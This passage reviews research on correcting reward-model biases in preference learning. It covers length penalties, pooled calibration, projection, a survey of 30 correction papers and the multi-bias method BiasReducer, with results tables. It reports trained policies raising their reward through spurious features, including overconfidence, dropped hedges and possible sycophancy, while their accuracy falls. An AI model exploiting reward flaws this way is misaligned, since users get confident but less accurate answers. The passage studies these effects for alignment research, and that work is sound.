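Lamparth and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects other behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general requests, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The penalty strength λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer lost 8 points for every 100 tokens.

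The trained policies then answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions, giving a probability with each answer, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
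| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. The evidence at λ = 4 is weaker because those changes were of borderline statistical significance. The size of the accuracy loss at λ = 8 is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty, and its width suggests that some runs lost much more accuracy than others.

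Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when training can no longer raise the score through length and raises it through another feature instead. That feature could plausibly be confidence, because hedges add words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Under a length penalty, a policy that drops its hedges is therefore penalized less for length and also tends to get a higher score from the reward model.

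The reward model also had other biases that the trained model could move towards. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit that found Skywork-Llama-8B favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a language model judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

The length of a policy's answers can also be linked to other habits in its writing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Favouring short answers could therefore also favour agreeable ones, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.

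### Displaced bias or lost content?

Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a length penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for 0.04. If the penalty had only moved the bias from length to confidence, one would expect much the same answers in firmer wording.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as displacement because a second spurious feature changed and quality fell. Their rule doesn't require the change in that feature to have caused the drop in quality. The penalty could have made the policy more confident and, separately, worse at producing facts.

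Lost content is another possible explanation, but TriviaQA is a poor test of it because a correct answer is often just a name, which leaves little content for a penalty to remove. The stable MMLU score suggests the policy can still recognise correct answers it no longer produces. More frequent refusals could also lower TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues think this unlikely, but they did not measure refusals.

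Several further tests could distinguish these explanations:

- People could count the needed points in the policies' answers to open-ended questions. Fewer points would show lost content, while the same points in firmer wording would suggest displacement.
- Researchers could check whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues propose this test, and a negative result would undermine their explanation.
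- They could repeat the λ = 8 runs with a second correction that removes any reward for confident wording. If accuracy returned to about 0.56, confidence was probably responsible. If confidence fell but accuracy stayed near 0.41, the length penalty had done other damage.

Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing weaker versions of any correction that lowers quality. If a weaker version improves on no correction, the original was too strong, but if every version does harm, the correction is removing useful information. In this experiment, λ = 4 did not improve TriviaQA accuracy, though smaller values might.

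### A calibration that works only on average

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Zeyu Huang and colleagues' calibration on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. Each reward model selected the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the calibration. By one measure, the calibration almost removed the length bias. The average size of the correlation between length and score, across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

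Only the within-prompt correlations matter for best-of-N selection, and they look different. The win rates in the table compare the answers selected after each correction with those selected before it, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
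| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer models have negative correlations, though the AllenAI model's was already negative. Three of the four correlations are further from zero than before.

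Correcting a reward model's length bias can make it penalize longer answers. Suppose that among answers to the same prompt, an extra 100 words raise the score by 0.1. When answers to all prompts are pooled, the figure is 0.4, because the pooled trend also reflects differences between prompts. A calibration fitted to the pooled answers subtracts 0.4 per 100 words, so within each prompt an extra 100 words now lower the score by 0.3.

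On GSM8K the calibration had the opposite effect, and all five models ended with positive correlations between length and score, possibly because harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores. The trend pooled across problems would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would favour longer solutions to the same problem. The AllenAI model's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

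Most of the damage was smaller than that. The calibration's AlpacaEval win rates are all within 2 points of 50 per cent, and Lamparth and colleagues used its default strength for every model. Fein and Lamparth also helped develop the projection method that did better. They derived its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, so it directly targets the correlation this test measures. Even so, the AllenAI model did worse with projection than with calibration.

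### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the policy's true quality changes and whether any spurious feature other than the target changes. The examples in the table are hypothetical, except for the one for harmful displacement.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features | Example of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change | Answers lose their padding and nothing else |
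| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes | Answers lose their padding and become better overall, but flatter the user more |
| Displacement | Stays the same (neutral) or falls (harmful) | At least one changes | Answers become shorter, more confident and less accurate, as at λ = 8 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change | Answers lose a needed warning along with the padding |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change | The reward stops favouring triple spaces, which the policy never wrote |

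In a sixth class of corrections, the outcome depends on the audit set used to build the correction. For example, a length correction fitted to human choices might succeed, while one fitted to a language model's choices might make the policy more sycophantic.

Scores on a fixed audit set can't always show whether a correction removed the bias, replaced it with another, or reversed it, so a developer has to examine the answers that result from optimizing for the corrected reward.

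### What thirty published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough evidence to certify success in their sense.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the evidence on other spurious features is incomplete | 12 |
| The evidence does not show what the correction did to the policy's quality | 13 |

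Two of the five failures, those of the calibration and projection methods, come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retest, but both methods also improved results for some reward models. In another case, Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data by length. On one dataset this lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, yet the resulting policy won just 44 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected one.

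The gains in the twelve works in the middle row, including those of Zhao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, may be real successes. But besides the corrected bias, three of the twelve tracked only length or refusals in the policy's answers, and the other nine tracked no other feature of those answers. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment.

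Some results also change when another team repeats them. ODIN is a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. In its developers' tests, policies trained with ODIN did better than uncorrected policies at equal answer length. When Bu and colleagues built their own version, the policy trained with it won 28 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31 per cent.

A correction can damage a reward model before anyone trains a policy on it, as Wang and colleagues (2026) found when they gave some preference pairs less weight in training to improve results on parts of RM-Bench. Accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by about 44 points. They traced the drop to the reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

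The survey doesn't show that most corrections fail. It counts a success as contaminated if even one spurious feature changes slightly, and a correction in the last row may have worked without anyone measuring whether it did.

### The case for correcting one bias at a time

Developers rarely know all of a reward model's biases in advance, and many appear only after training. Lamparth and colleagues accept that developers will have to correct biases in rounds, because nobody can fully specify a learned reward for open-ended tasks at the start. Waiting for a complete list before correcting any of them would leave known biases in place.

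Correcting biases one at a time makes the effects of each correction easier to study. If a developer changes only the length term and the policy becomes more confident, that change is the likely cause.

An imperfect correction can still be worth making. Users may prefer an accurate answer without padding even if it sounds slightly overconfident. Similarly, regrouping rubric criteria recovered some, but not all, of the appropriateness lost under summed scoring.

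Correcting two biases in turn, such as length and then sycophancy, gives the same reward as correcting both at once if each correction subtracts a linear term estimated from the original reward on the same audit set. The results can differ if developers estimate the second term from the already corrected reward, or if a correction is non-linear.

The main objection to correcting biases one at a time is that each correction can strengthen another bias. A developer who removes length bias may unknowingly increase overconfidence, then correct the overconfidence and increase yet another bias. Measuring several features after every correction reduces this risk, even if each correction targets only one.

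### Correcting several biases together

*BiasReducer* chooses from a set of prepared corrections for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. It works in three steps.

1. An encoder learns one internal measure for each feature from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites.
2. For each feature, the method finds the direction C in which the reward model's activations vary with that measure. It then edits the weights w that turn an activation into a score: w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C. It chooses the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on validation data within a set limit.
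3. On a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. This step doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

The edit in step 2 has the same effect on the score as Fein and colleagues' projection along C with α = λ, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The methods differ in how they find the direction, set its strength and decide which biases to correct.

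The researchers tested five reward models on three benchmarks designed to expose bias. Combining several corrections raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. A single correction chosen for each dataset raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, at least about three quarters of each combined gain. Using the same correction on every dataset raised it by 6.6, 10.1 and only 1.0 points, which suggests that the choice of bias to correct matters more than the number of biases corrected.

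The 18-point gain comes from human comparisons in which style conflicts with preference. The original reward models chose the preferred answer 32.8 per cent of the time, and the corrected ones chose it 50.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The correction removed much of the models' tendency to choose the wrong answer, but on average they still could not reliably pick the right one.

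Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies that the researchers trained with GRPO on the original and edited versions of one reward model.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
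| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies gave shorter, less verbose answers under the edited reward than under the original, and their measured sycophancy was also lower. Judged quality rose for Qwen and was almost the same for Llama.

This comparison does not include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that worsened under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty. The judge's quality ratings might not reflect a change in either. Measuring both in the same GRPO runs would show whether correcting several biases together keeps them from worsening.
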